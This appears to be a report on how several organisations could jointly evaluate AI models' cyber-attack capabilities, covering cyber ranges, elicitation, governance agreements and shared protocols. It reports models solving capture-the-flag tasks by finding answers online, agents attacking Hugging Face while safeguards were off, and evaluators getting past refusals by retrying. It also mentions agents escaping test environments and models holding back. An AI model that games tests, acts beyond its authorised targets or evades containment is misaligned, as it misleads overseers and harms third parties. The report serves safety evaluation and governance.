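# Federated Evaluation of AI Cyber Capabilities: Coordination, Data Sharing and Trust Between Organisations

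## What a cyber capability test is and why several organisations would run one together

A cyber capability test measures how well an AI model can attack or defend computer systems. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and specialist security firms run them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. In a federated evaluation, several organisations test together under one protocol, and each keeps control of some of the models, tasks, computing environments or data. Organisations would do this because the strongest models and the best tests often belong to different owners, who are reluctant to share them with each other. Very little federated testing of AI cyber capabilities has taken place so far.

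### One test from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested AI models since 2023, built a test called "The Last Ones". It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a person or a model can carry out a multi-step attack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has four subnets and about 20 hosts, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

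A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators place it in an agent scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. On each turn, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it on a machine inside the range and returns the output. The test takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that confines the attack to the machines meant for it.

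The model starts with a foothold in the network, a goal and a budget of tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt on "The Last Ones", far more than a model can process at once. The scaffold therefore replaces earlier turns with a summary that the model writes (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). In the cyber tests, the model was also told whether it had completed the whole task, but got no hints about partial progress.

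An attempt ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up the budget. It produces a transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote, ran and received, and a score, which here is the number of steps completed. Evaluators repeat the attempt several times because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3.

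With only ten attempts per checkpoint, scores of 3 and 6 successes do not establish on their own that the newer checkpoint was better. The exact 95% binomial confidence intervals for the true success rate overlap widely, running from about 7% to 65% for 3 in 10 and from 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is some further evidence that it was better, since the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete that range.

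The token budget matters as much as the number of attempts. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens on its collection of shorter tasks so that it can compare models over the years, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI lifted the cap. McFadyen and colleagues conclude from experiments on seven benchmarks that scores depend on the protocol, and they recommend reporting performance as a curve over increasing budgets. Organisations that want to compare results therefore have to agree on the protocol, including the number of attempts and the budget, as well as the model.

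### Four kinds of test

The earliest cyber evaluations were question sets, which are cheap to run and easy to repeat. They measure a model's security knowledge but give little evidence of whether it can break into a system.

Capture-the-flag tasks, which evaluators borrowed from hacking competitions, come closer to a real attack. The model must exploit a weakness in a target system to find a hidden string, the flag, and a program can check the answer. AISI has 96 of these narrow tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded non-expert could manage to ones that call for a decade or more of experience. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. However, each task tests only one skill or a few, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines.

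Ranges test whether a model can string steps together, but they are not fully realistic. The range "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI responded by building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

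Zero Energy, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), shows how much goes into such a test. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its architecture. The models started on an attacker's machine with no login credentials for the company's network, and had to recover the password hash of an administrator account in the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test still had no human security team for the models to evade. Even a carefully reviewed environment can contain mistakes that change what a score means. In this one, a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

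The last kind of test uses real software. Irregular, a security company that builds evaluations for AI developers, gave GPT-6 Astra targets that included the JavaScript engine of a common browser. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a memory-corruption flaw and wrote an exploit that ran code inside the affected process. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so the exploit alone would not have taken over a normally configured browser. Tests of this kind are the most realistic, but they also leave the evaluator with a working attack on software that other people use.

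A model's performance can vary considerably between kinds of test. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it finished the "The Last Ones" range in 1 of 10 attempts. The two institutes also used a benchmark in which the model is given a known vulnerability and must produce a complete exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 produced no full exploits, while leading US models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. The range result alone would have understated the gap between Kimi K3 and those models.

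### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

Commercial models have safeguards against misuse, such as training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and separate filters that block them. If a model refuses to attack a server, an evaluator can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards stopped it. The difference matters because safeguards can fail. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested.

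Evaluators who want to measure a model's underlying capability therefore try to disable or bypass its safeguards. This is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, which also includes better prompts, better tools and larger budgets. AISI tested the models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. The safeguards on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, are often easy to bypass. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

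With a closed model, this kind of access is among the most sensitive a developer can grant, because it provides a capable attacker without the usual restraints. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards as part of its testing procedure when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it believes, based on retrospective tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident of its own, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced in October that most of the work could resume. A developer that is reluctant to give one outside evaluator access to an unfiltered model has more reason to be reluctant when several are involved.

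### What makes an evaluation federated

In a federated evaluation, several organisations follow a single protocol while each keeps control of some of the models, tasks, environments or data. Each participating organisation is a partner. A site is a partner's computing environment where test runs take place. The coordinator is the partner or other body that maintains the protocol and collects the results.

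Federated evaluation resembles two more familiar arrangements, the outside audit and the public benchmark. In an outside audit, one evaluator gets access to a model, runs its own tests and reports the results, as AISI did with Mythos Preview in April. With a public benchmark, anyone may download and run the tasks, but nobody guarantees that two teams used the same settings. Public tasks and their solutions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which can then recall answers instead of working them out. Evaluators call this contamination. A federated evaluation has a fixed set of partners who agree on the settings and can keep at least some of the test materials private.

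The parties to such an arrangement have different concerns. The developer holds the model and worries that an unreleased or unfiltered version will leak, or that a badly run test will make the model look more dangerous, or less capable, than it is. The task owner may be a government institute or a private firm such as Irregular, whose tests OpenAI and Anthropic both use, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. It risks losing the secrecy that makes its tasks valuable. Zero Energy, for example, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, and a leak could quickly spoil that work. Some tasks would also help a real attacker, which is why AISI withholds the details of its high-risk ones.

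The partner that runs a site risks its own network and reputation, because an agent that escapes will escape from that partner's machines. The coordinator depends on everyone else's trust and loses it if partners suspect favouritism or cannot reproduce the combined result.

People who use the result have to base a decision on it, and several developers have published thresholds to guide such decisions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares them. OpenAI's "Critical" level, for instance, covers a model that can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The Zero Energy result is clearly relevant to that level, but a small simulated network with no defenders on duty is a weaker target than the wording suggests. Users fear relying on a result that doesn't support their decision,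 which could lead them to hold back a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

One organisation often fills several of these roles. AISI built "The Last Ones", ran the models through it and published the scores.

### The case for sharing the work, and the case for one evaluator

The most concrete argument for federation is that no single evaluator has enough good tests. In May 2026 AISI, one of the best-resourced public evaluators, had two cyber ranges and only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* had already noted that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area doesn't show that a model is weak in another. Partners with experience in areas such as industrial control systems or cloud services could fill gaps that a central team would need years to fill alone.

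Replication is another benefit. If a second site had also seen 3 successes in 10 attempts on "The Last Ones", the combined 6 in 20 would have narrowed the range of plausible success rates from 7–65% to roughly 12–54%. This holds only if both sites ran the same test, which is hard to ensure. Different results are also useful, since they may expose a fault like the misconfigured router.

Some test environments also cannot leave their owner's premises, so any test that uses them has to run there. A government, for example, may be willing to test a model against a replica of a sensitive network but never to send the replica abroad. AISI points out that state-backed evaluators can also draw on national security information that others lack.

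Independence is a reason to involve several outside organisations, but a weaker one than it first appears. Outside evaluators have fewer conflicts of interest than a developer testing its own model, and several are harder to pressure than one. But if they all rely on the developer's goodwill for access and use the same tasks and scaffold, their agreement adds less evidence than the number of organisations would suggest.

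Even so, a single evaluator is usually faster. AISI's early plan allowed one to two weeks for a light automated assessment, including reporting, and several weeks for the most intensive kind. Partners could easily spend that long negotiating before anyone runs a test. Joint work can still be quick. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. But that assessment involved only two institutes, which had begun to set up joint testing two years earlier, and the model was already on the market.

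A model or task can also leak from fewer places when one central evaluator runs the tests, and that evaluator can keep the same standard for years, as AISI does with its token cap. These advantages probably make a central evaluator the better choice for a quick check before a release. Federation is easier to justify when the necessary environment cannot be moved, or when a government would not act on a result it did not help produce.

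### How much has been tried

The closest published precedent is the July 2025 joint testing exercise of the international network of AI safety institutes. It was the network's third and had a cyber strand. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran it. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best-practice guidance, but AISI's account of the meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), mentions no fourth exercise.

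The Kimi K3 assessment appears to be the only joint cyber evaluation published since July 2025. The report names two institutes, but the assessment would be federated in the full sense only if each had kept control of part of what the test needed. There also appears to be no published cyber evaluation in which a developer kept its model, a separate owner kept its tasks, and several sites ran the tests under one protocol. For much of what such an evaluation would require, working examples come from other fields, including metrology (the science of measurement), medical AI benchmarking and the linking of cyber ranges for human training.

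## Dividing the work and the authority among the partners

Before anyone runs a test, the partners in a federated evaluation have to agree on who will do each part of the work and who will have the final say over it. The partner that does the work does not always have the final say. One institute may write tasks that another runs and scores, and a third may use its own machines to run tests it did not help design.

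### Four ways to divide a test

Partners can divide the work in four basic ways, and can mix them. In lead-run testing, one partner runs every test and the others contribute tasks or analysis. In parallel testing, every site runs the same task package (the instructions, machine images, scoring code and settings needed to run a task). In local testing, each partner runs its own tasks, or tests its own systems, under a common method and returns the results. In hosted testing, a neutral host collects models and tasks from their owners and runs the test for everyone.

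| Arrangement | Model | Tasks | Environment | Logs | Who reveals what to whom | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-run | The lead has access | Partners hand theirs to the lead | The lead's site | The lead keeps them and may share transcripts for analysis | The developer reveals the model, and task owners reveal their tasks, to the lead only | The model is sensitive, time is short, or one partner has far more capacity than the rest |
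| Parallel | Every site has access | Every site has a copy | Each partner's own site | Each site keeps its own and sends agreed records to the coordinator | The developer and the task owner each reveal their material to every site | Partners want to know whether a result holds up elsewhere, and the model is already public |
| Local | Every partner has access | Each partner keeps its own | Each partner's own site or systems | Each partner keeps its own and returns results | The developer reveals the model to every partner; partners reveal only methods and results to the coordinator | Tasks or systems cannot leave their owners |
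| Hosted | The host has access | The host has the only copy outside the owners' hands | The host's site | The host keeps them and releases scores | The developer and the task owners reveal their material to the host, but not to each other | The owners distrust each other but trust the host |

In all four, a developer can keep a closed model on its own servers and let testers send requests to it over the internet. This protects the model but exposes the tasks to the developer, because every instruction and tool result passes through its servers. The task owner then has to trust the developer as well as the partner running the test, unless technical methods keep the model and tasks apart.

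The international network of AI safety institutes relied mainly on lead-run testing in its second joint exercise, in February 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that France contributed an internal benchmark to the cyber strand and the UK ran the evaluations. Lead-run testing is quick to organise because only one team has to set up the environment. However, the other partners lose control of the tasks they hand over, and they can't check how the lead ran them unless the lead shares the transcripts.

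The cyber strand of the third exercise, in July 2025, came closer to parallel testing. Adan and colleagues list the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office as the three members that ran it. Testing at several sites increases the risk of leaks, but this matters less when the model is open-weight.

Local testing requires partners to reveal the least, but the results are the hardest to compare because each partner is testing on something different.

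Hosted testing has a recent example outside the cyber field. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a platform that grades models in selected areas using data held only there, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). No published cyber evaluation appears to have used it. A host like this can compare rival models on tasks that none of their developers has seen. But it is an attractive target for thieves because it holds everyone's material, and its neutrality is hard to guarantee if it has commercial or political reasons to prefer one result.

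### A UK exercise with nine organisations

The closest cyber example of local testing is a pilot by the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In weekly in-person hackathons, teams used frontier AI models to look for vulnerabilities in the government's public code repositories. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings from a month's work across nine government organisations, at a cost of £13,000 in tokens. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and the centre reports no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

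The centre gave every team a model to work with, brought in specialists from AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, and built on whatever had worked best each week. The teams used their own tools. One team passed each repository through six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous agent's conclusions. Another ran conventional scanning software first and then had a model investigate the output. A third wrote five reusable sets of instructions, based on an audit of hundreds of services. Departments handled checking and repair through their existing processes. The centre does not say where the teams kept their transcripts or whether they shared them.

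Some of the flaws were serious. In a repository supporting a key government digital service, an outsider could run commands on the project's automation server by posting a specially structured comment on a proposed code change. They could then have tried to extract the server's access credentials and tamper with the code.

The cost was about £32 per finding, excluding staff time, and the teams already knew about some of the flaws. The exercise shows that local testing can be quick and cheap, but it provides little evidence of how capable the models are. Nobody knew how many vulnerabilities the repositories contained, so we can't tell what proportion the 407 represent. The teams also used different tools on different code, and the centre concluded that how a team used a model mattered more than which model it chose. A capability evaluation would need a much tighter common method, with the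 same model version, budget and definition of a finding.

Working on public code also removed one of the main obstacles, because the code had already passed a review before publication and departments could send it to AI providers with little further checking. The centre plans to extend the work to closed-source systems in a second phase. For those systems, each department will have to decide how much of its code a provider may see.

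### How the United States divides the work

A lead organisation mostly runs the US arrangement. CAISI, which is part of NIST, tests developers' models, while other agencies and outside organisations supply expertise and tasks. By late October 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports.

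CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. The first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

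Slides from NIST (2026) describe what CAISI and AI developers exchange. Under memorandums of understanding, the developers give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release, and waive their terms of service so that its testers can try to break through the safeguards. CAISI confidentially shares its results to help improve safeguards and evaluation methods. Separate research agreements with partners such as the evaluator METR, the think tank RAND and Carnegie Mellon University give CAISI access to private benchmarks.

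One such agreement produced a set of 600 chemistry questions from the data company Scale AI, which keeps them private. A private owner of cyber tasks could contribute them in the same way, provided it trusted CAISI to keep them secret.

CAISI also chairs an interagency group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The taskforce's founding members in November 2024 included the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and ten Department of Energy national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. More than ten agencies took part by May 2026. Each member contributes expertise, infrastructure and other resources, and they work together on new tests and joint risk assessments. This lets CAISI draw on knowledge that a small evaluation team could not build up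 alone. A developer that signs with CAISI may therefore, in practice, be showing its model to evaluators from several agencies.

An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave other parts of the government a larger role. It instructs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Commerce, NIST's parent department, is only one of those the lead agencies must consult.

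The order also called for a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers can use it to ask the government whether a model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

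The White House said it had completed the framework on time (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 4 August 2026). It had not published the text by mid-August (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Officials were in talks with Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* (CADE Project) found no confirmation that any of them had agreed to submit a model.

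The framework resembles hosted testing, except that the host, the government, is not neutral. It would hold the tasks, run the tests and decide what the result means. Developers would reveal their models, but the government would share its assessments with them only "as appropriate". There are good reasons to classify tests that could help an attacker, but a developer that can't see the tasks can't easily tell whether a high score reflects a dangerous model or a badly built test. The order also includes no procedure for contesting a designation.

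It is also unclear which US body a prospective partner should deal with. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. In October the president announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and critical infrastructure operators. CISA has no visible role in the force, as Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

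CAISI may no longer control whether it publishes its findings. On 26 June 2026, US senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop releasing them. Gizmodo reported that one of the recipients, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave the order, and that CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to explain the reported order, as well as reports that CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with developers.

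Both letters rely on press reports. The halt was not total, since CAISI and AISI published their Kimi K3 assessment in July. But in November a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, described the regular assessments as still suspended.

### Who designed the joint tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues have studied how partners divide authority in practice in the most detail. They used the published reports of the network's three joint testing exercises to record what each of the ten member institutes did in each one. There are 29 records because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. Each record covers what the institute contributed to the design, whether it ran models itself, how it got access to them and how it was credited.

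The study separates two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. It includes setting the rules, such as the metrics and scoring, and the lesser power to contribute tasks under someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test depends on. An evaluator has it only if a provider can't withdraw these resources at will. A philanthropic grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own resource, while free credits from a cloud company count only in part.

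An organisation can have authority to design tests without authority to run them, or the reverse. Adan and colleagues use the term "dependent innovation" for partners that design tests but rely on others' infrastructure to run them, and "execution without design" for partners that run tests others designed. They place the EU's AI Office in the latter group because it ran cyber evaluations in the third exercise but has no recorded role in designing them. A partner with neither kind of authority, or with only limited input into the design, is in an "extractive collaboration". Partners with both have "constrained independence", limited mainly by money or staff.

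The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The report on the first exercise names only the three leads, so seven of the 29 records are blank. In the other 22, institutes led an exercise or one of its strands eight times, and ran models in all eight. Institutes in other roles ran models in only five of 14 cases: Australia in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office in the third.

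Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise. In the second exercise, Kenya annotated and analysed the models' Kiswahili answers. In the third, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and the tools for them, and helped analyse the transcripts from the cyber strand. Its role in the design had grown, but Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the design of that exercise, only Kenya did not run models.

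Canada's role was similar. It translated and annotated material in Cantonese and Farsi and contributed to the cyber analysis. Because Canada is rich, Adan and colleagues conclude that national income alone cannot explain who ran the models.

The division of authority may have affected the quality of the results. In the third exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the scorers. This concern applies less to capture-the-flag tasks, which are scored automatically, than to transcript analysis, where evaluators have to judge why an attack failed or whether a model was holding back.

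The researchers also studied 12 African evaluation projects. The only part that focused on cyber capability was the agentic exercise's cyber strand. African teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. In the two projects with high independence, the African teams controlled both. However, the definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat tests, which guarantees some link to infrastructure and weakens this evidence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as a pattern in a few cases.

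The study's most important limit is that it relies on published documents. An institute may have run models even if a report doesn't mention it. Documents also can't show whether an institute chose its role. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have preferred to specialise in language and analysis. The researchers plan interviews to find out how the institutes negotiated their roles. Until then, the records show that authority was concentrated in a few institutes, but not that anyone was excluded.

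### Direct access for everyone or a strong lead

Adan and colleagues argue that every participant in joint testing should receive model access and computing power directly, and should lead at least one family of tasks, including its scoring. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the datasets and tools they helped to build. Access terms should be written down and last several years. They judge that Kenya's role in the third exercise met none of these conditions in full. For example, Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors of the report, but Kenya has no documented right to rerun the tests.

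Fairness is one argument for direct access. Another is that a partner that has only seen the lead's output cannot vouch for it. If the lead misconfigures a range or gives the model too small a budget, partners without access will probably repeat the error without knowing it.

There are also practical reasons for a strong lead, especially in cyber testing. If ten institutes receive a model without safeguards, all ten have to contain it. If the developer refuses to trust that many, insisting on equal access would leave no institute with access. A single team also uses one scaffold and one environment, which removes many of the differences that make results hard to compare. Finally, someone has to be responsible for finishing on time, and 30 days is a short period for coordinating ten organisations.

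These reasons apply to some tests more than others. The first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, and the multilingual strand of the second used Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. All three are open-weight models, so protecting the model can't have been the reason for keeping the runs with the leads. Convenience and differences in computing power are more likely explanations. For models like these, the demand for direct access seems right, and meeting it would mainly require some extra computing time and support for smaller institutes.

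For an unreleased model without safeguards, a strong lead is probably the better choice, with some protections for the other partners. Those partners could see the full transcripts, and one of them could choose a sample of tasks for a second site to rerun. The partners could also take turns as lead, so that the same institutes do not build up all the experience. None of these would give a partner full independence, and no cyber evaluation appears to have tried them together.

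### What the agreement has to settle

Partners should agree on their terms in writing before testing starts, because once the results are in, each will know which terms would favour it. They can check those terms against AEF-1, a standard for independent third-party evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. As Adan and colleagues describe it, the standard requires that evaluators have enough technical access (at minimum, open-ended queries), computing power and time for a thorough assessment. Evaluators must also control the scope, methods and presentation of their results, and be transparent about how they worked.

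AEF-1 deals with an outside evaluator and a developer, so a federated agreement would have to apply it to each partner separately and add rules for how the partners treat each other. The standard is also demanding. Adan and colleagues found that none of the eight evaluations they examined with an African evaluator documented all the minimum conditions for the African participants. They suspect that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

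The agreement should set the scope of the evaluation: the exact model version, the state of its safeguards, the types of task and the decision that the result will inform. It should also say who may change the protocol after testing has begun. The evaluation needs a list of the systems the agent may attack, with their owners' written permission. Without an agreed scope, a partner could quietly drop a group of tasks on which the model did unexpectedly well or badly.

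**Access.** In addition to open-ended queries, cyber evaluators need a version of the model with reduced safeguards, a large token budget and a waiver of the usual terms of service, as CAISI has in its agreements. A 30-day access window leaves plenty of time to run a range such as AISI's Zero Energy, but not to build one, so partners need to have their environments ready before the developer hands over the model.

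Each partner should have the right to publish its own findings, but the developer should see them first. A reasonable clause would give the developer a fixed period to correct factual errors and ask for the removal of details that would help an attacker or expose trade secrets. After that, the partner could publish without further permission, and the developer could publish a reply. This would satisfy the AEF-1 requirement that evaluators control the presentation of their results. An open-ended right of review would let a developer delay a report until it was no longer useful.

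Both developers and governments can block a report. AEF-1 is meant to protect evaluators from the companies they assess, but the reported order to CAISI came from its own government. If every partner has a separate right to publish, and holds enough of the transcripts to use it, one government cannot suppress the whole result. However, no partner could use that right to publish the results of classified tests.

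**Conflicts of interest.** Partners should disclose who pays them and what they stand to gain from the result. In one of the African projects, a benchmark called Uhura, OpenAI provided free credits for testing and employed several co-authors, and its models were among those tested. Readers need to know this, though it does not make the findings wrong. Security firms that sell evaluations to developers face a similar problem, as do public bodies with several missions, such as CAISI, which both tests American AI and supports its adoption. A simple rule would be that nobody with a financial stake in a model may score it alone.

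**Funding.** The agreement should set out who pays for tokens, computing power and staff, and should commit the money before anyone knows the results. Tokens may be the smaller part of the cost, as the £13,000 UK exercise suggests. Staff and environments also cost money between evaluations, and all 12 African projects depended on time-limited resources. If a developer pays, it should not be able to withdraw the money because it dislikes the findings. To prevent this, the developer could pay into a fund that the coordinator controls.

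**Liability.** An agent that leaves its test environment may damage systems whose owners never agreed to the test. The partner running the site is the obvious one to pay, but the cause may lie in a task that another partner wrote or in model behaviour that the developer had failed to mention. The partners should decide in advance how to share the costs and who carries insurance. They also face legal risk. The June order, as published in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. Lawyers would have to judge whether that could cover an accidental escape, but written authorisation and a clear record of who controlled the agent would help.

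The agreement should also bind all partners to the same duties when something goes wrong. The partners could start from the ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued for incidents during training and evaluation, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

**Withdrawal.** Voluntary arrangements only work if partners can leave, but a developer that can take a bad score with it when it leaves can ensure that only its good scores are reported. A partner that withdraws should get its model or tasks back, with proof that the others have deleted their copies. The remaining partners should keep the results of completed runs, and the final report should mention the withdrawal. The agreement should also cover changes of government, including whether a successor body inherits the old commitments, because the US institute has had three names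 in two years and has renegotiated its early agreements.

Partners will sometimes disagree about whether an attack counts as a success, whether a run was valid or what a score implies. In the third exercise, human reviewers and automated scorers gave different verdicts often enough to show that such cases are not rare. The agreement should name someone who works for neither the lead nor the developer to settle questions of scoring. Where possible, that person should see the transcripts without knowing whose model produced them. Disagreements about what a result means are harder to settle by ruling, so it is better to let the dissenting partner publish its own reading in the same report.

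## Running the same test in the same way at every site

Once the partners have agreed who does what, they need a protocol, meaning written procedures detailed enough for every site to run the same test. Without one, they may mistake a site effect (a difference in results that comes from where and how a site ran the test) for a fact about the model.

Even with a perfect protocol, two identical sites will get slightly different scores because an agent's results vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. A score based on one attempt per task moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores still varied at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's choice of each next token should be most predictable. A shared protocol can only remove differences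 beyond this variation.

How strict the protocol should be depends on what the partners want to compare. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends always scoring outputs in the same way. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may fail to show what another can do. This suggests that in a federated evaluation, settings may differ between models, but every site should use the same settings for any one model.

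That guidance does not cover tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft that does cover agents, but the draft's practices are general, so partners in a cyber evaluation would still have to write the protocol themselves.

### What the protocol has to fix

| Item | What to write down | Why it matters |
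|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, state of its safeguards, and the service that runs it | A newer checkpoint or an active filter changes what the sites are testing |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and any other limits on the choice of tokens | They affect how many different approaches the model tries |
| Agent scaffold | Software version, treatment of long histories, and whether the model may give up | A model that loses earlier findings or stops early may solve fewer tasks |
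| Tools and prompts | Every tool, and the full text of every instruction | Models interpret unclear rules differently |
| Limits | Tokens, time and number of attempts | A low limit can cut off an attack that would have worked |
| Network access | The addresses the agent may reach | An open connection lets the agent look up answers, and a closed one can block software it needs |
| Machines | Exact machine images, memory and processing power | A missing file or a memory shortage can make a task unsolvable |
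| Scoring rule | What counts as success, and how to combine attempts | Two rules can produce different scores from the same transcripts |
| Exclusions | Which faults void a run, who decides, and whether the site repeats it | A site could otherwise drop only the runs it dislikes |

Network access is easy to get wrong. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag tasks from past hacking competitions, and many of these tasks have published solutions. When CAISI searched its own Cybench transcripts, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. CAISI now lets agents in its cyber tests install software packages and visit a list of approved websites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It also found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran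 it without. The benchmark's documentation had not specified a setting, and CAISI noticed the difference only when it read the other evaluators' transcripts.

Sites using the same benchmark can also end up running different tests. Cybench originally had 40 tasks. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, part of a public collection of ready-made tests, has had 39 since March 2026, when the maintainers removed one over its licence. Its documentation names Kubernetes as the default sandbox in one place and Docker in another. Both run software in isolated containers, but the Docker version gives the agent unrestricted network access, while the Kubernetes version can filter which internet sites the agent reaches. Partners should therefore name the benchmark version and set every option explicitly.

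### How Inspect Cyber packages a task

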